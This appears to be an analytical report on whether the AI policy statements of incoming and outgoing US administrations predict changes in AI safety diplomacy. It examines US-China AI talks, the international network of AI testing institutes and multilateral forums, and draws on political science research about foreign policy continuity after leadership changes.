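# Whether the AI policy preferences of incoming and outgoing US administrations predict shifts in safety diplomacy

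## What US AI safety diplomacy is and who conducts it

AI safety diplomacy is the work governments do with one another to reduce the risks of advanced AI, through talks, joint testing of AI models, declarations, and channels for warning each other when something goes wrong. The United States has taken part since about 2023. Joe Biden's administration sought agreements on AI risk, while Donald Trump's, which took office in January 2025, began by dismissing the subject. That February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," in a speech that Shivaram (2025) covered for NPR. The Journal quoted him as saying that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety", and according to Deseret News (2025) he refused to sign the summit's closing statement.

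Nineteen months later, the same administration and China agreed to set up a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

That sequence casts doubt on a common way of forecasting diplomacy. At a handover (the change from one administration to the next, from election day through the new team's first months), observers read what the newcomers have said about AI and predict that they will act accordingly abroad. Observers often have only these stated preferences to go on, and the Paris speech was about as clear as such statements get. How wrong the forecasts based on it were depends partly on which kind of diplomacy they covered.

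### Three tracks

One track is bilateral talks with China. Biden's officials held a single round in Geneva in May 2024, and talks resumed under Trump in 2026. After Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

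A much quieter track runs between government bodies that test AI models. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In November 2024 it founded an international network of these bodies with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members discuss questions such as how to choose a benchmark, how to draw out everything a model can do, and what to log during a test. They finished their first joint guidance around a meeting in Seoul in 2026, according to the UK institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

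The United States also conducts AI safety diplomacy in multilateral forums, namely the AI summit series that included Paris, the G7, the G20, and the United Nations. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

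American policy on one of these tracks can contradict policy on another within days. On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*). Trump was calling for the country to leave AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts that phrase with Xi's position. Late on 25 September, the White House published the agreement with China.

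Rejecting the UN's ambitions while accepting an incident channel with Beijing may be less contradictory than it looks. An incident channel regulates no American company, but a global standard might, and the British foreign secretary had just told the Security Council that the UK would seek a single set of standards when it takes over the G20 in 2027. If the administration objects to constraints on American firms, it can take both positions without changing its mind. But this explanation is very easy to produce afterwards, and it would deserve more credit if someone had written it down in February 2025.

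Rivalry with China also affects some diplomatic tracks differently from others, and can keep the United States in one group of countries while it refuses to sign another group's communiqué. Trump's first administration was reluctant to join the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body launched in 2020, and agreed only after deciding that membership would help reduce Chinese influence, according to Just Security's *The AI Presidency*, an article published in the weeks after the 2024 election. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, now gives similar reasons for staying in the testing network. Its *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among CAISI's aims there.

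The administration still takes part in some multilateral work, but it prefers to choose the partners and the topic. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington meeting of Pax Silica, his initiative on AI supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he urged governments not to approach AI mainly through restriction.

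### Who can speak for the United States

No single office below the president is in charge of US AI safety diplomacy. Kratsios, Helberg, CAISI's staff and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the China talks, work in four different parts of the government. The president can overrule any of them and commit the country himself.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis of who might staff the new talks with China, gives the fullest description of the offices involved. Most of the following table draws on it, but the entries for the president and the Trade Representative are based on their general powers.

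| Office | What it brings | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| President | Can commit the country and settle quarrels between departments | Has no testing staff of his own |
| National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff for foreign and security policy | Coordinates departments; helped to lead the US side in Geneva | Its senior staff usually leave with the president |
| State Department | Diplomats, and a bureau for arms control and strategic stability | Its envoy post for emerging technology did not survive the 2025 handover |
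| Treasury | Runs the trade talks with China; its secretary is close to the president | Small staff for the job, little history in AI |
| Commerce, with CAISI | Export controls, which require licences for goods such as advanced chips; the government's largest store of expertise in testing models | CAISI can only advise, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily |
| Trade Representative | Negotiates tariffs and trade agreements | AI safety is outside the job unless someone ties it to trade |
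| Energy, with its nuclear security agency | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024 | Covers a narrow set of dangers |
| National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies | Knowledge of cyber operations and of foreign capabilities | Awkward company at an early meeting with China |
| National Cyber Director | Helped to draft the June 2026 executive order on advanced models | Its remit is network defence |

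Asia Society describes an expertise-authority gap, in which the people who know how to test frontier models (the most capable at a given time) and the people with the power to make decisions are mostly different people. CAISI is the clearest example. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI all let it evaluate their advanced systems, but it can't license a model or stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. An executive order that month narrows this gap somewhat by inviting companies to give security agencies and CAISI up to 30 days with a powerful model before release, but the scheme is voluntary and mainly concerns cyber risks.

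China has a similar gap, which makes the problem worse because each side needs a counterpart who can follow the technical argument and ensure that promises are kept. Asia Society concludes that approval from the two presidents will create a channel but not a working process.

This account is persuasive about why talks might achieve little, but less so about why they start and stop. Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva channel primarily on its staffing by generalists, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe the American delegation as technical experts who faced Chinese political officials. These descriptions of the Americans seem incompatible. A simpler possibility is that a new president had no use for his predecessor's channel, in which case better technical staff would not have saved it.

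If no office is responsible for AI safety diplomacy, each new administration can choose a different department to lead it. The head of that department runs the negotiation and sets its agenda, and may be someone whose views on AI forecasters have not studied. Treasury, for example, has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy. Yet Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A forecaster who had studied only the speeches of the administration's AI officials would have missed Bessent's views.

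### What sort of promise it is

A commitment about weapons made in a televised remark is fairly typical of the legal form that AI diplomacy takes. American practice offers several stronger forms. A treaty, in the constitutional sense, needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A statute needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. The president can make an executive agreement without a Senate vote, on his own authority or on authority that Congress has already given him, and it can bind the country under international law. A political statement records what governments say they intend but is not legally binding.

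Most international AI commitments are weak. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States drafted and more than 50 countries endorsed, is explicitly non-binding. So was the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought the policy sensible, and their diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so.

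The September 2026 agreement was looser still in one respect, because the two governments announced it in separate texts that do not quite match. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the name Trump now prefers for AI, and Berkowitz reported the White House's claim that the two sides had agreed on the new term. China's State Council wrote "AI" throughout, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). A signed text would have required the two governments to agree on one term. The same summit did produce a promise of a memorandum of understanding, on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

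A new administration can abandon a political statement without asking Congress or announcing the decision, simply by sending no one to the next meeting. The same goes for most executive agreements, though properly withdrawing from a binding one may involve giving notice. Treaties are more durable, but George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. Statutes last best because repealing one takes another statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department licenses chip sales, has remained in force through two changes of administration, though presidents have rewritten the rules made under it.

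Policies can last without being written into law. Just Security's article argued before the 2025 handover that agencies had built up habits, procedures and guidance that had no basis in statute but would still be hard to dismantle. The testing network supports this so far, since it depends only on its members' willingness to take part, and the Trump administration has continued to do so. However, the network is only one case, and it takes little to maintain.

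### What would count as a shift, and as a prediction

The network also shows that finding a shift can depend on how it is measured. In December 2025, CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego, where they removed "safety" from its name. The UK government announced the change along with its own new role as the network's coordinator. A measure based on names would record a break with the Biden years, but one based on attendance would record no change.

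It helps to assess five aspects of US AI safety diplomacy separately: forum (where the United States shows up, and whether it sends anyone), agenda (what its delegates are willing to discuss), staff (which office leads, and whether it has people who know the subject), commitments (what the government promises, and in what legal form), and money (what it spends on the work, for instance on CAISI's testers). A change in vocabulary alone is a weak shift. In the network's case, the forum stayed the same, the stated agenda moved towards measurement, and the British took over coordination.

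A preference-based forecast is a forecast that an administration will act abroad as its stated preferences suggest. To test one, someone has to state it before the outcome is known, specify which track and which of the five things it concerns, and set a deadline. It then has to be more accurate than the continuity forecast, which is that the new administration will keep doing what the last one did, and which requires no knowledge of the new team. For example, a forecast that Trump would keep the United States in the testing network, even if correct, would be weak evidence that his team's preferences predict policy, because the continuity forecast would have been the same.

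Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people made forecasts just after Vance's speech in Paris. One relied on the speech and gave a 5 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree on an AI incident channel. The other relied on Biden's record of talking to China and gave a 30 per cent chance. The Brier score, a common way of scoring such forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. With a deadline at the end of 2026, the event occurred, and the first forecaster scores about 0.90 and the second 0.49. With a deadline at the end of 2025, it had not yet occurred, and the same forecasts score 0.0025 and 0.09. The deadline alone changes which forecast scores better, so a critic who chooses it in hindsight can favour either one.

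Real forecasts from the handover were rarely so specific. Just Security's article reported an expectation that Trump would take an even harder line on China over AI, but also suggested that change might be "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Both views were reasonable in December 2024, but without dates or probabilities they would fit many outcomes.

Even precise forecasts could be tested against only one handover, because only one has taken place since AI safety became a subject of diplomacy. Scoring several outcomes from that handover, on three tracks, provides more observations, but they are not independent, because the same president and the same events influenced all of them.

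## How often a new leader changes foreign policy

Forecasters need a base rate for how often foreign policy changes when a new leader takes over, because one handover can't show how much a change of president usually matters. Political scientists have studied about a century of leadership changes and mostly find that new leaders in democracies depart from their predecessors' foreign policy less than new leaders elsewhere do. The main exception is trade, which AI safety diplomacy resembles in some respects.

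### From supporters to policy

Much of this evidence comes from Brett Ashley Leeds of Rice University and Michaela Mattes of the University of California, Berkeley. In their theory, every leader depends on a supporting coalition, the groups in society that help the leader win and keep office, and these groups have interests abroad. Exporters, for instance, want open markets, while firms that compete with imports want protection. A new leader who depends on the same groups as the last one has little reason to change policy, but one who depends on different groups should move policy towards what those groups want. Leeds and Mattes (2022) argue in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* that democratic institutions limit this change by reducing both a new leader's wish to alter policy and the opportunity to do it.

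New democratic leaders are less inclined to change foreign policy because they need so many supporters that they probably share some with their predecessors. Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, says a leader needs half the vote in a system like the American one, compared with the support of perhaps 5 per cent of the population in an oligarchy. Two leaders who each need half the vote will both seek support from voters in the middle.

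Suppose each leader needs the support of a share *c* of the population. If supporters were drawn at random each time, a fraction *c* of the old coalition would also belong to the new one, which is half of it in the democracy but only a twentieth in the oligarchy. Supporters are not drawn at random, however, and the overlap that size alone guarantees is 2*c* − 1 of the population. That is 20 per cent when *c* is 60 per cent and zero when *c* is 50 per cent. In an evenly divided two-party country, then, the argument only works if some voters switch parties or both parties court the same people.

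A leader who wants a new policy may still fail to get it, because legislatures, courts and officials can block or slow the change. South Africa remains in the International Criminal Court because its judges ruled that the government could not leave without parliament's consent. As president of the Philippines, Rodrigo Duterte announced that he would move away from the United States and towards China. He largely didn't, and Mattes attributes this partly to a bureaucracy used to working within the American alliance.

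The chance of a change is roughly the chance that the new leader wants it multiplied by the chance that a leader who wants it succeeds. With made-up values of 0.6 and 0.9, a dictatorship has a 0.54 chance of a change. With 0.4 and 0.5, a democracy has a 0.20 chance. But if a democratic leader controls the policy alone, such as whether to send anyone to a meeting, the second value rises to 0.9 and the chance of a change to 0.36. Presidents have this kind of control over most US AI safety diplomacy because it rests on neither treaties nor statutes. Any continuity the theory predicts here would therefore come mainly from successive presidents sharing supporters, and much less from anyone's ability to block a change.

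### A century of transitions

To test the theory, researchers have to identify when the coalition has changed, which is harder than identifying when the leader has. Leeds, Mattes and their collaborators built a dataset to do this, called Change in Source of Leader Support (CHISOLS). McCaig (2016), in *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition*, describes its first version, which covers 2,412 leaders from 1919 to 2008 in all 169 countries with more than 500,000 people. For each transition, the researchers asked whether the new leader drew primary support from different groups in society than the old one. In a democracy, the usual sign is a change of governing party. Bill Clinton taking over from George H. W. Bush would count as a change of coalition, but Bush taking over from Ronald Reagan would not.

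Coalitions change more often in democracies than elsewhere, so if democracies have steadier foreign policies, it isn't because the same groups stay in power.

A yes-or-no code loses information. Mattes says Joe Biden kept much of Donald Trump's trade policy partly because both men were competing for blue-collar workers. A coder going by party, however, would record a new coalition in January 2021. Her explanation may well be right. But if a change of party can count as a new coalition when policy changes and as an overlapping one when it doesn't, the theory fits either result unless someone measures the overlap in advance.

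For the 2022 book, Leeds and Mattes extended the analysis to 2018 and examined four areas of foreign policy. They chose areas that differ in how sharply the issue divides society, how much control the leader has, and whether international law binds the government.

| Area | What they measured | Who decides, and what binds | Democracies after a change of coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military alliances | Whether a state breaks off an alliance | Legislatures often have a say; alliances can be binding treaties | Steadier than non-democracies |
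| Votes in the UN General Assembly | Change in a state's voting pattern from one year to the next | The executive alone; not binding | Steadier than non-democracies |
| Economic sanctions | Whether a state ends sanctions it has threatened or imposed | Legislatures sometimes have a say; UN sanctions can be binding | Steadier than non-democracies |
| Trade | Change in imports between pairs of states | Varies; some trade falls under binding agreements | More likely to shift, as in non-democracies |

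In all four areas, policy was more likely to change when the new leader had different supporters. For sanctions, however, the pattern appears only when the United States is excluded, because America is, in Mattes's words, "a very stable sanctioner". This exception matters here because this report is about the United States, whose sanctions policy changes less than the general pattern would suggest.

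Earlier research supports the result for alliances. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Leeds, Mattes and Vogel studied bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. Non-democracies were more likely to end an alliance early when a leader with new supporters came to power, but such a change made no difference in democracies.

UN voting is a more demanding test of continuity than alliances, which may survive just because leaving a treaty is troublesome. A government can change its vote at the next session without asking its parliament or breaking any promise. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, compared a new measure of General Assembly voting patterns with the data on leaders' coalitions and found that voting patterns shifted when coalitions changed, especially in non-democracies. They conclude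 that democratic institutions also encourage consistency in areas that leaders could easily alter in the short term. Smith (2016), in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, reached a similar result by measuring how closely each country's votes align with those of the United States. New leaders who depend on few supporters often realign their countries, while those with large coalitions produce more moderate shifts.

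This evidence compares types of countries and transitions. It gives forecasters a reason to start by predicting continuity in any democracy, but it does not provide a percentage they could have applied to AI in January 2025.

These studies also don't test whether a leader's speeches predict policy, because the researchers recorded who supported a leader, not what the leader had promised. Even if policy usually changes after a new coalition takes over, stated preferences might be a poor guide to which policies change. On that question Mattes offers only anecdotes, and they are mixed. Duterte announced a realignment that mostly did not happen. Observers expected Giorgia Meloni to pull Italy away from the European Union, but in her first year she kept close to her predecessor's policies. The coalition agreement of Olaf Scholz's government in Germany promised a foreign policy based on values,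 but the idea of not selling weapons to Saudi Arabia "immediately fell to the wayside". New leaders in the Philippines and Fiji, however, did become more confrontational towards China. Mattes picked these cases to illustrate an argument about stability, so they can't show how often stated preferences fail to predict policy.

### Whether AI safety diplomacy is more like trade or UN voting

The likelihood that a new leader will change AI safety diplomacy depends on which of the four areas it resembles. If it is like trade, a new coalition should make a change more likely even in a democracy, so observers in January 2025 had reason to expect one. If it is like UN voting, they should have leaned towards expecting continuity.

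Trade is the obvious comparison. The theory is about groups that gain or lose from a policy, and of the areas the book covers, trade is the one where those groups are easiest to identify. AI companies and chip makers likewise have a lot of money at stake in what Washington agrees with other governments, particularly on export controls. No law keeps most of these commitments in place.

But the lack of a treaty is weak evidence of volatility. General Assembly votes aren't binding either, and democracies were steadier there. Mattes stresses that trade is highly salient and creates clear winners and losers among voters. Very few Americans can have based their 2024 vote on whether the United States should attend meetings about how to test AI models. Most AI safety diplomacy looks more like a UN vote on all three features that Leeds and Mattes used to choose which policy areas to study. It has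 divided the public little so far, the executive decides it, and international law does not bind it.

Commercial interests matter mainly for export controls, which decide who may buy an expensive product. The incident channel with China costs AI companies almost nothing. It seems better to treat export controls as trade and the testing network as closer to UN voting. Talks with China could be either, depending on whether negotiators use issue linkage, which means making progress on AI safety depend on something else, such as tariffs. A quiet dialogue about accidents could survive a handover because so few people care about it, but if it were part of a trade bargain, it would take on that bargain's supporters and opponents.

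Political scientists also disagree about how a change of leader affects trade. McGillivray and Smith had earlier found that in systems with large coalitions, such as democracies, trade between pairs of states stayed fairly constant whether or not the leader changed. The findings may differ partly because the 2022 book singles out leaders with new supporters. A study of all leader changes would also include successors from the same party, which would dilute any effect. Even so, there is less evidence that democracies are volatile on trade than that they keep their alliances.

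### Averages and a polarised country

An average over a century of democracies might not describe the United States in the 2020s, because polarisation can weaken the sources of democratic continuity. In the theory, these are voters whom both parties want and institutions that can restrain a leader. In the arithmetic above, polarisation moves the overlap between two coalitions from the level expected by chance towards the guaranteed minimum, which is zero when each coalition is half the country.

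The Stanford political scientist Kenneth Schultz examined how polarization affects American diplomacy in a 2017 article, "Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy". According to the Niskanen Center's summary, he argued that presidents would find it harder to win bipartisan backing for risky steps such as treaties, that the parties would draw different lessons from failure, and that allies and adversaries would hesitate to rely on American promises because policy swings when a new party takes office. In a 2020 piece for the Carnegie Endowment that drew on Schultz's work, a former career diplomat complained that commitments now "expire at the end of each administration".

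Rachel Myrick of Duke University has developed the argument furthest. In her dissertation, *Partisan polarization and international politics*, she accepts that democracies are generally better than other states at keeping policy stable when leaders change, sending believable signals to adversaries, and honouring commitments. She argues that extreme polarisation undermines these advantages by eroding the constraints that produce them, both vertical (voters who would punish a leader) and horizontal (institutions such as legislatures and courts). Her 2025 book extends the argument. According to Review of Democracy's *When Democracies Start to Self-Destruct* (2025), she sees extreme partisanship as a danger to global stability as well as to government at home.

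*Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick 2026) discusses Iran, a case that counts against the continuity forecast. Barack Obama's administration negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal as a political commitment and never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. Trump campaigned against the deal and left it in 2018, so a forecast based on his speeches would have been right. Most AI commitments have the same weak legal form. They have not yet attracted nearly as much partisan anger, and its absence may be what protects them.

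Some statistical evidence covers only the United States. A University of Gothenburg thesis, *Stability or Change?*, compared American votes in the General Assembly with those of 169 other states from 2009 to 2024. Alignment with both Western and non-Western states fell under Trump and rose under Biden, as Schultz and Myrick would expect. This is consistent with the finding that democracies are steadier than dictatorships, since American policy can swing and still be steadier than a dictatorship's. However, the period contains only two handovers, and alignment can also change because other governments change their votes or the assembly votes on different things.

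Friedman (2024) argues in *International Security* that the parties are polarised over an expanded foreign policy agenda, but that neither has abandoned the long-standing commitments both used to support. He adds that early Cold War bipartisanship could not have sustained the newer kinds of commitment either. If he is right, NATO is fairly safe, but there is little reason to expect the same of AI safety diplomacy, which is one of the newest items on the agenda.

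In a 2023 interview, Mattes defended the view that US foreign policy is fairly stable from one president to the next, using Trump's first term as the hard case. Trump left the Paris climate agreement and the Iran deal, but he never took the country out of NATO, which Congress voted overwhelmingly to support. Congress also stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. The largest changes came in trade, which fits the book's argument. Biden then kept the trade war with China and completed the withdrawal from Afghanistan that Trump had begun. Mattes thinks the two presidents differed most in rhetoric and in policy towards Russia, where the invasion of Ukraine forced a response.

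The examples do support her, but how often foreign policy seems to change depends on whether one counts abandoned agreements or kept alliances. The examples also depend heavily on Congress, whereas a president can drop AI talks without its consent.

Asked about the 2024 election, Mattes predicted continuity on China, because any president would face the same rival, and on trade, because the candidates were competing for the same voters. She was more worried about Ukraine. By April 2025 she had revised her view. In *Flooding the Zone*, Mattes (2025) called the volume of change in Trump's first hundred days "unusual for a democracy" and suggested that polarisation and democratic backsliding might explain it. Republicans controlled Congress, Trump dominated the party, and the administration had gutted much of the bureaucracy. As a result, many of the restraints of his first term were gone.

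She also sorted the changes by how predictable they were. Tariffs, hostility to international organisations, and more confrontation with China were "arguably predictable in nature, if not in extent and speed". The dismantling of the foreign aid agency USAID and the claims on Greenland and Canada were surprises. This supports preference-based forecasts, although she sorted the changes after the events. The hostility to international organisations has lasted, as the administration's stance on AI at the UN shows. A forecast of more confrontation with China would have looked very accurate in April 2025 but much less so in September 2026.

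So the polarisation objection is a serious one for American foreign policy in general, but it is harder to judge how well it applies to AI safety diplomacy. Congress and the courts barely restrained presidents on this subject to begin with, so there was less restraint to lose than over NATO.

### Where the comparison breaks down

UN votes and alliances also differ from talks about a new technology in ways unrelated to polarisation. An alliance continues by default, whereas a dialogue ends unless somebody schedules the next meeting. A new administration that ignored both would therefore appear in the data to have kept its alliance and dropped its dialogue. This alone should make continuity less likely for AI talks than for alliances.

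A government can vote at the UN by itself, and it does so many times a year, often on resolutions similar to earlier ones, so researchers can tell whether its policy has stayed the same. Biden's officials held one round of AI talks with China, so it isn't obvious what a successor would have had to do to continue his policy.

Talks also need a willing partner, and a study of arms sales suggests how much the other side can matter. In *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, Mehrl (2025) used worldwide data from 1950 to 2022 and, contrary to his expectation, found no drop in orders to a country's existing suppliers after it changed leaders. This held even when the new leader had different supporters, and even in highly personalised autocracies. One explanation he considers is that exporters use weapons to gain influence, and so have their own reasons to keep a relationship going. China might likewise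 want to keep talking to a president who had dismissed AI safety, or refuse to talk to one who was eager to discuss it.

A rival may also react to the handover itself. According to Binghamton University, researchers who examined disputes between rival countries from 1918 to 2007 found that they were more likely to escalate when a democracy had a new leader from a different party than the last one. Foreign adversaries want to find out what such a leader is like. A bad first year between Washington and Beijing might therefore be a poor guide to what either government wants from AI talks in the long run.

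Finally, supporters know roughly what they want from a tariff because they have lived with tariffs for generations. They have had only a few years to work out what they want from AI safety diplomacy, and the models' capabilities have changed greatly in that time. Mattes accepts that international shocks can change policy whoever is in office, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did in Germany. The theory also concerns differences between successive leaders, but the US position on AI talks with China changed between February 2025 and September 2026 under one president, with no change in the coalition that brought him to power.

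## What the 2025 handover ended, kept and refused

The US position on AI talks with China had already changed once, at the handover, when Trump's officials let Biden's talks lapse. But they stayed in the testing network and did not replace Biden's main directive on AI and national security until June 2026. How sharp a break the handover was depends on the policy and on the date, because the administration had changed its position again on some subjects by February 2026.

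### What Biden's officials left

Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, and their officials held the only round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American delegation's leaders were Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. According to a Chinese account translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, he brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

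Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, but neither tested models for a living. That may be why later accounts differ on whether the Americans were generalists or technical experts.

Afterwards each government publicised its complaints. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese had objected to American "restrictions and pressure". Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese treated worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

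The meeting produced no joint statement, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) later judged that it had failed to deliver meaningful progress. That judgment is fair, though neither government had promised much. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, described a meeting of mid-level officials who had set low expectations. The commentary proposed human control over nuclear weapons as a subject for later talks.

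Biden and Xi took up that subject six months later in Lima, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before. He did not think anyone was about to let AI make a launch decision, and he presented the statement as a first step. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would honour it, he replied, "No, obviously not", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

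The Lima statement shows that officials were still negotiating about AI late in 2024. But they never held a second round of the Geneva talks, though Biden stayed in office for eight months after the first.

Biden's team also tried to make AI diplomacy a standing duty of the government. In October 2024 Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 tasks in it that agencies were required to carry out. One made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies willing to submit their models for testing. Another gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI. The strategy was to cover the UN and the G7, and to include guidance on dealing with competitors as well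 as allies. The deadline was 21 February 2025, a month into Trump's term, which in effect left the strategy for his diplomats to finish.

The United States chaired the testing network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after the election. Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent claims about a text it was given. According to NIST's *Fact Sheet*, the testers learned that small differences in method could change the results. This is the practical case for having a network, since two governments can't compare their test results until they run the tests in the same way.

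The hosts also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content and its risks. USAID, which Trump's officials would soon dismantle, was to provide $3.8 million of this, the largest contribution for the first year.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the delegates in San Francisco that "this room is bigger than politics" and that no party had an interest in dangerous AI. That week, O'Brien and Ortutay asked Trump's transition team what he intended and got no reply (*US gathers allies to talk AI safety*, 2024).

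### What Trump's team said it wanted

Trump's campaign gave little indication of how he would approach AI safety diplomacy. Anyone forecasting it from the 2024 Republican platform had to extrapolate from one promise, reported by Time, to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". That order, number 14110, was mostly domestic. O'Brien and Ortutay pointed out that Trump had not made clear which parts of it he disliked or what he would do with the AI Safety Institute.

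Trump kept the promise on his first day, in an order that revoked dozens of Biden's actions, as the notes to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* record. Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy. That review covered NSM-25, because Biden had issued it to carry out a section of the same order.

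The January order named several White House offices to help write the plan, but not the State Department or the Treasury. Most of the people setting out the administration's AI preferences were therefore not the ones who would later negotiate with China.

Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February was the first statement of preferences directed at a foreign audience. Adamson and Madhani (2025) described it for the Associated Press as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, a sympathetic opinion piece, counted the Chinese Communist Party among the audiences Vance was warning. Hodges also quoted Vance's concession, which most summaries of the speech leave out, that his argument did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

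That line would have helped a forecaster only slightly, because it left room for some safety work without indicating which work or with whom. The rest of the speech was a complaint about regulation, which a reader could reasonably have mistaken for opposition to all safety diplomacy. An administration can be hostile to European rules without objecting to testing models or warning a rival about an accident.

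The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, with a chapter on what it called international AI diplomacy and security. The law firm Davis Polk counted about 16 policy actions in that chapter, out of more than 100 in the whole plan. In the plan, the administration said it wanted to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards around the world and build them into "an enduring global alliance". It also promised to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies and enforce export controls more strictly.

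Some of Biden's safety agenda survived under other names. AGORA's archive entry *2025 AI Action Plan* lists evaluations, national security assessments, biosecurity and interpretability (research into how models work inside) among the plan's priorities. The plan dropped any proposal to discuss shared risks with China, which it describes as a competitor for influence and a country to keep advanced chips away from.

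Even on chips, the plan did not reliably predict what the administration would do. In December 2025, five months after his administration had called for tighter enforcement, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip far more powerful than any Biden's rules had allowed.

### The same president in 2019

Trump's first administration had been friendlier to international AI principles. In May 2019 the United States joined 41 other governments in adopting the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. One principle is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology official, went to Paris to speak in support of the principles. He is now the president's science adviser and rejects global governance of AI.

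Trump's domestic orders from that period used similar language. Shaw recounts that the 2019 order treated safety and security concerns as barriers to AI adoption and called for technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems. The 2020 order directed agencies to use AI that was "safe, secure, and resilient". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies adopted ethical principles for AI in the same term, and Just Security argued that Biden's officials had built on all of this work. In NSM-25, Biden also told the State Department to keep its new norms consistent with the OECD principles that Trump had supported.

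Neither the president's party nor the identity of the president determines the American position on AI safety. Donald Trump was president in both 2019 and 2025, but the US took different positions in those years.

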